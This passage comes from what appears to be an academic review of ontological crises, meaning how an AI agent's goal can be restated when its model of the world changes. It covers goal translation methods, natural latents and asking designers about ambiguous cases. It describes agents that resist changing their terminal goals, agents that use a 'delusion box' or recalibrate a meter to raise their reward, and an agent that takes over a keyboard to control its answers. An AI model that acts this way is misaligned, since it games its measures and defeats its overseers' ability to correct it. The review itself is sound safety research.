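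An agent from 1775 might have the goal of keeping phlogiston out of the air in mouse cages. Once it accepts Lavoisier's theory, it has to conclude that every cage is free of phlogiston, including one where the mouse is suffocating. Taken literally, its goal is met whatever it does. If it restates the goal as supplying oxygen, it recovers the old distinction between good air and bad. The restatement works because phlogiston theorists had picked out a real difference, and because it is obvious why anyone would have wanted the phlogiston gone.

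Perhaps neither is true of the case Tegmark describes. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first promotes compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. It is much less clear what would play the role of oxygen here. It might be compassion or happiness, or nothing might fill that role.

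An AI in this position wouldn't necessarily stop. Suppose it still thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that souls exist. If they do, raising church attendance would send 10,000 more of them to heaven, and building a hospital would send 100. The expected gains are 10,000/1,000 = 10 souls and 100/1,000 = 0.1 souls. Raising church attendance is still 100 times better, as it was when the AI had no doubts, because the worlds without souls add zero to both plans. If the AI has no other goal, it will keep raising church attendance because of a theory it has almost entirely rejected. All plans tie only if the probability is exactly zero. Pärnpuu attributes a similar prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, an AI told to make diamonds, defined in terms of indivisible atoms, might decide that its evidence of smaller particles was an illusion and choose its actions for the possible worlds in which atoms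 were fundamental.

Tegmark suggests that other goals, such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life, could also turn out to be undefined. His example about souls shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often, since many people doubted that souls exist long before anyone thought of programming an AI. It is much harder to imagine discovering that mice do not exist or that they have no grip strength. The risk is greatest for goals that name something nobody has observed directly, such as "the rate of ageing", rather than something people can observe, such as "the age at which this mouse died".

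Pärnpuu's category of *warrantless goals*, or goals that turn out to be unfounded, covers two different problems. In one example, an agent has to locate a sister who doesn't exist, so its goal has no object. In the other, people in the Middle Ages build a machine to eradicate disease by killing witches. Discovering that the killings don't reduce disease would remove the reason for the goal, but the machine could still identify and kill the kind of people its makers would have called witches. Pärnpuu's machine measures its success by the level of disease, so it can learn that killing people isn't working, whereas a machine with the terminal goal of killing witches would have no reason to stop.

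### Cases the old concept never had to settle

In 1931, Harold Urey discovered a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as the usual kind. Water made with it, called heavy water, looks like ordinary water and undergoes the same reactions, though at different speeds. Nobody had needed to decide whether "water" included it, because natural water contains only a trace. A chemist can reasonably count it as water, but someone who has to keep mice alive can't, because mammals die once heavy water replaces about half the water in their bodies. Both would still count rain, river water and tap water as water, as people did before the discovery.

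Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, shows how many such cases an ordinary concept leaves open. He considers Bostrom's thought experiment of a superintelligence that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, and asks whether it should count staples, clips too flimsy to use, clips in a computer simulation, or clips only 20 nanometres long. He also asks whether ordinary clips would still count if nobody could ever use them because the AI was turning all the paper and people into more clips. If a paperclip has to have some chance of holding paper, the AI has a reason to leave some paper and people alone, and Petersen concludes that the AI would then be considerably less threatening.

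Petersen's borderline cases matter a great deal to an agent that maximizes. A 3-centimetre paperclip is 1.5 million times longer than a 20-nanometre one, so its metal would make about 1.5 million cubed, or more than 3 billion billion, of the tiny ones. If the tiny ones count, the AI has almost no reason to make any other kind. An agent that has to supply an office with 10,000 paperclips can avoid the question by making the usual sort. An agent's ability to act without settling a borderline case therefore depends partly on whether its goal has an upper limit.

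A trained network might not show any sign that it has met a borderline case. If it recognizes paperclips by a learned score, it will also score a 20-nanometre clip. The agent would then have an answer to whether the clip counts as a paperclip, although nobody chose that answer and nothing in the training examples settled it.

Petersen thinks an agent can settle such cases without changing its goal. He draws on *specificationism*, the view that part of practical reasoning is filling in aims that are too abstract to act on. On this view, an agent that decides whether staples count is working out what its goal is, by asking which reading fits best with everything else it believes and wants. This is plausible for staples, but less reassuring when several readings fit equally well and lead to very different worlds.

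Some borderline cases come from changes in how people live or talk, which Pärnpuu calls *social context*. He describes an agent that looks after people's health and defines a human being as a biological organism with certain DNA and body parts. It might harm a patient with artificial limbs and computer chips in the brain. The agent could learn from how people speak and behave that such a patient is still a person. But in a society that kept slaves, it would have learned in the same way that slaves were not people.

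### Whether a term keeps its referent

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what happens to a word when the theory behind it changes. According to *causal theories of reference*, people attach a word to a thing through contact with it, for instance by pointing at samples, and later speakers inherit the connection. What speakers believe about the thing matters much less, which is why the philosopher Hilary Putnam held that "meanings just ain't in the head" (quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, people in 1700 were already talking about H₂O when they said "water". Raatikainen reports the proposal that two theories can be compared as long as their terms refer to the same things, even if the meanings change. Some philosophers of science have welcomed this proposal, and many have criticized it.

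If these theories are right, a goal may survive a scientific revolution without any translation. The mouse agent's designers could point to a group of old mice and a group of young ones and tell it to slow whatever underlying condition separates them. The agent would then learn from a discovery about ageing what its goal had referred to all along. But the groups differ in many underlying ways, and pointing to them doesn't specify which difference the designers meant.

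Pointing also makes it hard to explain how a term can refer to nothing. Fire caused people to talk about phlogiston, so a purely causal theory has trouble explaining why the word didn't refer to whatever happens in a fire. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that only a theory combining causes with descriptions can account for such terms. A designer would therefore give the agent both samples and a description that the thing has to satisfy, so that the agent can recognize when nothing satisfies it. *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* (2005) argues that even causes and descriptions together can be insufficient, because what a concept refers to also depends partly on what scientists use it for. Its example is "homology", the biologists' term for a structure that different species share, such as the human arm and the wing of a bat. On this account,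 a goal would also need a record of its purpose.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, doubted that words keep their referents through a scientific revolution. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he points out that students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together with Newton's laws. Learning that a body's mass determines how much a known force accelerates it, for instance, teaches them both a law and how to use a word. If one of these terms changes, the others normally change with it. Kuhn called two theories *incommensurable* when no common language can fully express both. Someone translating between them has to decide which aspects of the original matter most, and responsible translators may decide differently.

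On Kuhn's view, an agent with a goal about mass can't just replace the old word with a new one. There may be no restatement of the goal that gives the same answer in every case, and two careful agents could restate it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes a case in which even familiar objects were reclassified. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus's did the reverse. An agent told to send a probe to every planet would have had to remove the sun from its list and add the Earth.

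But Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are impossible to compare. He also believed that people can learn the language of an old theory even where they can't translate it, much as someone becomes bilingual. An agent could do the same, and use the old vocabulary to work out what its designers had been trying to say.

Philosophers still dispute whether a change of theory can change what a natural kind term refers to. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* accepts that the reference of such terms can change, but finds that those who attribute this to changes of theory have not conclusively shown it. Paul Feyerabend, who along with Kuhn popularized the idea of incommensurability, applied it even to temperature, which Pärnpuu treats as one of the easy cases. An evaluator can often leave the dispute unresolved, since a thermostat, for example, kept responding to cold rooms in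 the same way whether or not "temperature" changed its meaning.

### Two existing typologies

Pärnpuu sorts findings by how the new model of the world relates to the old one. Changes of *granularity* describe the same things in more or less detail. These range from cases with bridge laws, through multiple realizability, to incommensurability, which he considers the hardest. Changes of *context* keep the same level of detail but place the goal in a wider, narrower or socially different setting. He argues that these problems need different methods, and that researchers should begin with the easy ones instead of seeking a universal solution.

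In one of Pärnpuu's examples of context, an agent drives people to work to raise economic growth, then learns astrophysics and finds that one car journey makes no visible difference to the universe. Pärnpuu thinks the agent might lose interest in driving. But dividing the value of every plan by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the agent should keep driving unless the wider universe offers it something better to do.

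In 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published an informal typology, which Pärnpuu reprints, that sorts crises by what happens to the agent rather than by how the models are related. Armstrong sees no danger if the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI, though he thinks this is very unlikely. If the goal is completely scrambled and the AI can't affect how well it does by the new standard, the danger is low. If the AI can affect it, the danger is very high, although people may notice the change. Armstrong gives his highest rating, "maximal", to a goal that has acquired a lot of noise, because the change would be difficult to detect. A little noise is somewhat less dangerous because some precautions may still work.

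The rating of "low" seems too optimistic. The AI whose goal involved souls could do almost nothing to advance that goal if its best theory was right, but it kept building churches because there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory was wrong. A more capable AI might seize a great deal of power because of a similarly small chance.

In Pärnpuu's terms, the split in "ageing" is a change of granularity without a simple bridge law, so more data about mice may not be enough to repair the mouse agent's goal. Armstrong's scheme focuses an evaluator on whether anyone would notice a bad repair. If the agent gave every mouse drug Y, its reports would show slower ageing on average, and the laboratory might not realize for a long time that the deadliest process had not slowed at all.

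### How people have restated their aims

Humans have been through many such findings. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai looks for a method in how they responded that AI designers could copy, but doesn't find one. He begins with a robot that collects spare change around a house and whose goal refers to everyday objects. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal is defined over a list of objects with shapes and colours, and the new model supplies particles instead.

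People can still pursue their goals after learning particle physics. Dai thinks this is because they keep their everyday model of themselves, other people and ordinary matter, along with the values that refer to it, and use physics only where it improves a prediction. A doctor can use what chemistry has established about anaesthetics without having to define pain in terms of particles. Dai calls this approach "rather clever", but doubts that it would work in a future where people had countless copies of themselves or merged into group minds, because the everyday model assumes that each person is distinct from others.

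An agent could imitate this by keeping its old model for evaluation and using the new one for prediction. That would be enough for temperature and for most dealings with water. It wouldn't help the mouse agent, because its old model assumes that ageing has a single rate, and the evidence shows that it has several.

Loss of religious faith looks like a better precedent. *Ontological Crisis* (pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness), a reference page for AI safety researchers, calls it a clear human example of such a crisis. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who stops believing and still wants to help the poor, but now justifies it by the common good. Dai replies that this is a mild case, if it is one at all, because only the gods are gone from a world of gods, people and matter, and everything else the believer cared about is still there.

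One comment on Dai's essay suggests why the loss could still be severe. Suppose someone ranks God's displeasure above every other evil, so that lesser concerns matter only when God is indifferent. Such a person can almost ignore the lesser concerns in practice. If they then stop believing in God, preferences that had hardly ever influenced a decision determine all of them. Pärnpuu's Christian recovers because she had other reasons to help the poor, but Tegmark's AI had only one goal and so would have no other reasons to act on.

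Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no good restatement exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled way of carrying their values over, and evolution may have put our everyday concepts together too haphazardly to allow one. Another comment raises the opposite problem. If the robot only has to keep collecting change in the kind of house it was built for, a great many restatements would work, and adding requirements may never narrow them to one.

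The debate over free will supports this. According to a further comment, some people who encounter the evidence that humans are physical systems reject that conclusion. Others revise their idea of free will to make it compatible with physics. Both groups have the same evidence, so the evidence alone doesn't determine which response they choose.

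## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

Designers can prepare an agent for an ontological crisis by giving it a *goal translation* procedure, which restates the old goal in the terms of the new model. Most proposed procedures assume that the goal is an explicit utility function, so they wouldn't apply directly to a trained network, which has no written utility function to translate.

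### Goals stated in observations

Designers can try to avoid translating the goal by stating it in terms of *percepts*, the signals that reach the agent's sensors. A scientific revolution may change what the agent thinks causes those signals, but they still arrive in the same form.

AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict what it has seen. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted total of predicted reward. One program could describe a world of atoms and another a world of quantum fields, but AIXI would need only the reward each predicts, so it would never have an ontological crisis. Demski and Garrabrant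 point out that no real computer can run AIXI.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People build agents to change the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also comes from a system the agent may try to manipulate. The mouse agent, for instance, could raise its score by recalibrating the meter that measures grip strength.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) restates a similar argument that Ring and Orseau made in 2011. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes, including observations of a perfect reward of 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from ignoring the box if the box exists. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P, and ignoring it has an expected reward of at most rP + (1 − P). The agent therefore prefers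 the box whenever P is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.71 if r is 0.6. Exploration can push P above this threshold, because an agent that investigates the box can become almost certain that it exists. Hibbard notes that the argument falls short of a complete proof, but it shows how an agent could keep its goal through every change of ontology and still fail to do what its designers intended.

### De Blanc's map between two models

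De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate a utility function over states of the world. His method covers *finite state models*, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state. Both the move and the observation can be random. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another matrix, A, lists the probability of each observation in each state.

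The translation uses a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so φ gives probabilities. It might match a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. If U is the old utility function, the agent values each new state s at

(U∘φ)(s) = sum over old states t of φ(t given s) × U(t)

which is the average value of the old states that s corresponds to. The map has to run from new to old because only the old states have values.

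De Blanc wanted φ to depend on how the models work, not on the names of their states. If the two models are nearly identical in structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. To find such a map, he also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ needn't be an exact inverse of φ.

A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. Take the prediction of what an action will do in the new model. One can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the observations should agree as well. With the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the program looks for the maps that minimize

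Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The products are read from right to left, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ means "translate, act, translate back". D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, summed over all the states. It measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero when the two are the same. If a model is certain of an outcome and the simulation gives that outcome a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. If the simulation gives it one quarter, the divergence is 2 bits.

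De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can move left or right, stays put if it runs into an end, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them step by step. The table shows the best map from ten runs, and its last column applies that map to a goal that he did not consider.

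| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Value if the goal was "right end" | Value if the goal was "third cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal "right end" carries over as (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent walks to the end of the longer corridor. "Third cell" becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent prefers the fourth cell. This is right if its designers meant "the second-to-last cell". If they chose the third cell from the left because it contains a power socket, the agent will stand one cell past the socket. The old utility function, (0, 0, 1, 0), fits both intentions, and comparing the two models can't determine which one the designers had.

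Even "right end" is slightly ambiguous. De Blanc mentions, as a stretch, that the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected, which would keep it three steps from the left end, as before. His method instead puts the agent at the end, where its sensor gives the same reading as in the old goal state.

The two corridors also match less closely than the result suggests. If the agent moves right from the middle of the five cells, it always reaches cell 4. Simulating that move through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 36 percent and the right end 50 percent, because the old corridor is too short. Calculated from de Blanc's printed maps, about 10 bits of mismatch remain across the 18 possible moves in the two models, so even a good translation normally leaves some mismatch.

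The method returns the best maps its search has found, even if every possible map is poor. Since φ must match each new state to some mixture of old ones, it cannot show that a new state corresponds to nothing in the old model. The AI that wanted to send souls to heaven would still get a translated goal, attached to whatever in its new model behaved most like a soul. Anyone using the method would have to set a limit on the mismatch and tell the agent to stop and report when the mismatch exceeded it.

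De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. If each model represents 20 yes-or-no facts, it has about a million states, so φ alone contains about a trillion numbers. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, but laboratories often make discoveries because they have new instruments. De Blanc suggests that designers could give an agent a family of models and translate its goal into all of them before switching it on. That would help only if the family included the model the agent eventually adopted.

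### Goals that describe what to look for

Hibbard proposed that designers write a *specification*, a description that the agent matches to something in its world model after it has learned that model. The description can include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. If the goal is to keep John Smith healthy, the specification might contain his name, address and photograph, and the agent would have to learn enough about the world to recognize him and judge his health. Hibbard assumes that designers will have algorithms for the matching.

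His first test case amounts to a machine with three lights, and the agent can see two of them. The agent earns 1 point at each step if it correctly reports the state of "the environment variable that is not observed". It doesn't know at first that there is a third light, but it can work this out. When the first light is on and the second is off, at the next step they are sometimes both off and sometimes both on. The pattern nearly always repeats every seven steps, and two lights have only four combinations, so the pattern must also depend on something the agent can't see. The shortest model that fits the pattern has one hidden light, and the specification refers to that light.

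This agent also has a delusion box, since it can replace what it sees with anything it likes. Hibbard shows that it won't, because its points depend on the hidden light in its model and it learns about that light by watching the other two. It has to keep watching because the pattern has a 1 percent chance of breaking at every step. He gives two such examples but no general proof. In a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model would lose this reason to keep watching.

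If nothing in the learned model matches the specification, Hibbard says, the agent may fail or keep learning in the hope of finding a match. Continued learning could cause trouble for an agent built to make discoveries. If it were told to protect something that doesn't exist, it might investigate forever, and from outside it would look much like an agent with too large an exploration bonus. A designer could prevent an endless search by setting a deadline for the agent to give up and report that it has found no match.

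A specification may also match several things. For example, "the process that makes old mice frail" would fit all three processes the mouse agent discovered. Hibbard recognizes this possibility but has no rule for choosing among the matches, and relies on designers to make valid assumptions about the environment and write flexible specifications.

As the agent keeps learning, it may attach the specification to something else. For example, if someone installed a sensor for the hidden light, the words "not observed" would no longer describe the light, so the goal would no longer refer to it, even though the light itself had not changed. A description based on what the agent does not know is therefore a poor choice for an agent whose job is to find things out.

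### The diamond maximizer

A goal that seems precise runs into the same difficulty. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it is easy to define physically. *Ontology identification*, an article for Arbital, an online reference project Yudkowsky started, measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. It then works through some ways to build the agent.

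One attempt is to modify AIXI to maximize diamonds instead of reward. But AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs, which it treats as black boxes that output predictions. A program could predict a camera's images perfectly without containing anything that a designer could recognize as a diamond. In the article's extreme example, the program simulates a universe where a civilization evolves and then gets the civilization to make the predictions. To count the real diamonds, the utility function would have to locate that civilization and decode its thoughts, which would work only if somebody there had already calculated the number. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it would take control of its camera and show itself pictures.

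Another attempt, called AIXI-atomic in the article, allows only hypotheses in which the world consists of the indivisible atoms of pre-nuclear physics. Each atom has a type, with carbon as type 6, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The program can then measure the amount of diamond simply by counting the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

But AIXI-atomic can't represent protons or quantum fields. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, the simplest explanation it can express is that a giant computer, built of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to its camera. This explains the prediction that an AI would dismiss evidence of smaller particles as an illusion. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the giant computer, and it isn't clear what the agent would do in ours. Its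 utility function would still be exactly the one its programmers wrote, so a check for changes to it would find nothing wrong.

The designers wanted the agent to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and to go on counting. The article calls this *utility rebinding* and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it. A formula would also have to handle borderline cases such as carbon-14, which has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Somebody who knew nothing about neutrons could not have said whether it should count.

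*Ontology identification* suggests limiting the agent to hypotheses stated in terms of objects, causes and categories. The goal could then refer to the causes of pictures of diamonds, or to things bound to four similar things. An agent might need both descriptions, because silicon crystals also fit the second. If the language of these hypotheses could not naturally describe the real world, the best hypothesis might again be a simulation of the world running inside something else.

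This problem could arise long before an agent discovers new physics. An agent with limited computing power would represent an aeroplane by its wings and engines rather than its atoms, and it would change its representations whenever it found more efficient ones. The mouse agent might compress thousands of gene measurements into a dozen numbers to save memory. If its goal referred to one of the original measurements, it would have to translate the goal even though it had learned nothing new about mice.

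### Letting the parts inherit the value of the whole

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that when an agent learns that something it values consists of certain parts, it should by default value those parts, in that arrangement, as it valued the whole. In the article's example, a species that values warmth for its own sake learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could conclude that nothing is really warm and that winter is no worse than summer. The recommended default is to accept that warmth is a kind of motion and go on preferring summer.

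An agent that has stopped valuing heat has no inner conflict, and neither does one that values the motion of particles, so consistency doesn't settle the choice between them. The article argues that it isn't very sensible for someone still undecided to end up valuing nothing. This may persuade a person who already feels drawn to warmth. An agent that followed its old utility function literally would have no such feeling, so its designers would have to build in the default before the crisis came.

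The default works less well when a concept splits. Arbital's example is a species that has always valued "heat" and discovers that the heat of a chilli pepper has nothing to do with the heat of a fire. By default, both kinds of heat would keep their value, but the discovery might give the species a reason to stop caring about chillies. For the mouse agent, the default implies that all three processes of ageing matter, but not how much each one matters, which the agent would need to know to choose between drug X and drug Y.

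Arbital also suggests asking what people would have come to value if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it. The laboratory could ask what score it would have written if it had known about the three processes from the start. This question works better for a concept that has split, because the answer could include weights for the three processes. But an agent would need to know a good deal about its designers to answer it on their behalf.

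### Concepts that every good model contains

Designers may be able to avoid some of these repairs by choosing concepts that will survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another, even if the other model looks completely different.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with *latents*, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent, Λ, can be calculated from Bob's latents, whatever they are, as long as they fully explain the connection. Her own latent also has to explain it fully, which is the condition of *mediation*:

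P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)

Once Alice knows Λ, the first observation tells her nothing more about the second. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has her guarantee exactly when Λ also satisfies *redundancy*:

H(Λ given X₁) = H(Λ given X₂) = 0

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ, so either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies them. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives its temperature, and once that is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of another.

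If Bob's latents explain the whole connection between the two observations, they must contain any information the observations share. Redundancy means that both observations contain Alice's latent Λ, so Bob's latents contain it too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially explains the connection. So if Λ can be calculated from any latent Bob might use, it can be calculated from each observation, which is what redundancy requires.

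A comment on the online version of *Natural Latents* explains why mediation is also needed. Without it, Alice's latent could be a constant, such as the number 7. Bob could always "calculate" that constant, but it would be useless in a goal.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for error. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the winner (the side that came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Both batches nearly always have the same winner unless the coin is almost fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first. The theorem implies that knowing only the coin's bias leaves at most twice as much uncertainty about the winner, or about 0.12 bits. So a scientist who had never thought of counting winners could recover Carol's concept almost perfectly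 from a theory about bias.

Designers could use the conditions to check a concept before putting it in a goal. Imagine that tests of muscle reveal processes A and B exactly, tests of the kidneys reveal B and C exactly, and the three processes vary independently. The average rate of ageing fails the redundancy condition, because it depends partly on C and the muscle tests contain no information about C. Process B meets both conditions, because either set of tests reveals it and, once it is known, the muscle results contain no further information about the kidneys. Any later theory that fully explains the link between muscle and kidney results will contain B in some form.

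B may still be the wrong thing to value. If process A kills the most mice, a goal stated in terms of B would translate perfectly into every new theory but miss the main cause of death. The conditions identify concepts that are safe to translate, but the designers still have to find one that captures what they want.

Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observation and the observations are independent once that quantity is known. The theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions about the two observations. An old theory and a new one usually agree about familiar cases, as Newton's and Einstein's do about airliners. But the theorem does not apply where their predictions differ, which is often where the meaning of the old goal is in doubt. Even where it applies, it shows only that a translation exists. As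 Wentworth and Lorell say, agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* separately proves the central result, that any full explanation of a connection between two observations contains whatever both of them reveal. The strict form of redundancy may leave out concepts that a looser, probabilistic form would include. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that the strict form loses no generality, but they report in the post introducing *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

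Some everyday evidence suggests that different minds settle on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so babies must already have picked out most of the things a word might mean. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and the concepts in separately trained networks partly overlap. This makes it more likely that a new model will contain something like the old concept of a mouse. It is weaker evidence that the new model will contain something like the old concept of "the rate of ageing", on which human experts don't agree.

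### Outcomes nobody had thought of

Economists and philosophers have studied a related problem under the name of *growing awareness*. Ordinary probability theory describes how to revise one's confidence in possibilities already on a list, but not how to add one that nobody had conceived of. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a new possibility comes up, the agent shifts some probability to it from the old ones, keeping the ratios between the old ones the same.

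To see what the rule leaves open, let the mouse agent give a drug a 30 percent chance of slowing ageing, worth 10 points, and a 70 percent chance of doing nothing. The drug's expected value is 3 points, and a reliable diet is worth 4, so the agent chooses the diet. It then realizes that the drug might slow only one of several processes, and gives this a probability of 20 percent. The old possibilities shrink to 24 and 56 percent, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 7. If the new outcome is worth v points, the drug is now worth

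0.24 × 10 + 0.56 × 0 + 0.20 × v = 2.4 + 0.2v

The drug is better than the diet if v is more than 8. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the agent keeps its old values for the old outcomes, but those values don't determine v. The rule doesn't determine the 20 percent either. An agent could follow the rule and still have no way to choose between the drug and the diet.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that even the old ratios shouldn't always stay the same, because a new possibility can change what the existing evidence supports. If treated mice run around more than untreated ones, the agent might reasonably conclude that the drug slows ageing. Then it occurs to the agent that the drug could be a stimulant. It would now expect lively mice even if the drug had no effect on ageing, so it should become less confident that the drug slows ageing, relative to the hypothesis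 that it has no effect on ageing. Preserving the old ratios is a sensible starting point, but an agent needs some way to notice when a discovery undermines them.

### Asking people about ambiguous cases

An agent can also remain uncertain about what its goal means. It keeps several possible translations of the goal, gives each a probability, and asks its designers when their answer would be worth the trouble of getting it.

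The mouse agent's three treatments, compared earlier, show how this could work. The table gives each treatment's percentage reduction in the rate of ageing under each interpretation.

| What "slow ageing" means | Diet | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the deadliest process | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Lower the average rate | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| Slow whichever process is fastest | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent thinks the three interpretations are equally likely, the diet has an expected score of 20, drug X about 22 and drug Y about 9. Without asking, it would use drug X. If it asks first, it can use the best treatment for whichever interpretation its designers choose, for an average of (50 + 27 + 20)/3, or about 32. Asking therefore raises the expected score by about 10 points, and the agent should ask if the drawbacks of asking amount to less than that. The calculation assumes that a point under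 one interpretation matters as much as a point under another, which is a value judgement.

An overconfident agent would rarely ask. If it assigned 95 percent probability to the first interpretation and split the rest equally among the others, the answer would be worth only 0.75 points. A small penalty for interrupting people would then keep it from asking, even if it was wrong. The correct interpretation may also be missing from its list. The laboratory might have wanted mice that stay active until shortly before they die, and an agent that hadn't considered this would offer its designers three wrong options. An evaluator could test for both faults by giving the agent deliberately ambiguous goals and recording when it asks and which options it offers.

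Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that intelligent systems didn't yet need to translate their goals automatically, because programmers could more easily do it by hand. Pärnpuu expected manual intervention to become harder as agents learned things their programmers hadn't foreseen. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same difficulty from the more capable agent's side: it has to respect the goals of people who can be manipulated and who aren't using the right ontology. Designers asked to choose between processes A, B and C may not understand the question. The agent could instead describe two mice, one that lives longer and one that stays strong for longer, and ask which result they would prefer. This works as long as the alternatives differ in ways people can recognize.

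People may also have no answer yet. *Ontology identification* compares carbon-14 with chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities and lack others. The old concept of a person doesn't settle whether to care about chimpanzees as one cares about people, so a designer who answers such a question is partly deciding what the goal will be from now on.

Some hope that an agent could learn a concept from a limited set of answers to factual questions and then apply it correctly everywhere. A discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle. Applying the concept to new cases may require an understanding of human values, but if the answers covered only facts, it is unclear where the information about values would come from. One participant replies that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists between what counts and what doesn't. For carbon-14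 and chimpanzees, that assumption is in doubt. A more modest agent would apply the concept only where its examples clearly settled the matter and keep asking about the rest.

Finally, the agent has to know whom to ask. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical agent whose goal defines its programmers as made of carbon atoms. Once the agent concludes that the universe contains only quantum fields, it can't find its programmers to ask them what "programmers" means. Designers could instead tell it to obey whatever someone types at a particular keyboard, but that goal would be stated in terms of percepts, and the agent could get any answer it liked by taking over the keyboard.

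## Whether capable discovery and a fixed goal conflict

A procedure for goal translation helps only if the agent still cares about the goal while it translates. A capable agent might drop a goal that a discovery had put in doubt. Many writers on AI risk think a rational agent wouldn't do this. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls their reasoning the *finality argument* and rejects it. He thinks an AI with a general understanding of the world may well change its terminal goal as it learns.

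### The finality argument

The physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave an influential version of the argument, which Bostrom later developed. It has four premises:

1. The agent has a terminal goal, and it chooses the action that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It judges a change to its goal in the same way, by the goal it has now.
3. It can predict that after the change it would act on the new goal.
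4. Acting on a different goal would usually achieve less of the present one.

The agent will therefore usually refuse to change its goal. Tegmark illustrates the argument by asking whether anyone would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill the people they love. People would refuse because they judge the implant by the love they feel now.

The conclusion includes "usually" because changing a goal sometimes serves the old one. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it, so it makes keeping its promises a terminal goal and lets others verify this. An agent might also delete part of its goal if that part took a lot of memory to store and would hardly ever matter. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that an agent may rewrite its goal to carry it over to a new ontology. He counts this as a change in how the agent represents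 its goal, but his critics doubt that the goal stays the same.

### Which agents keep their utility function

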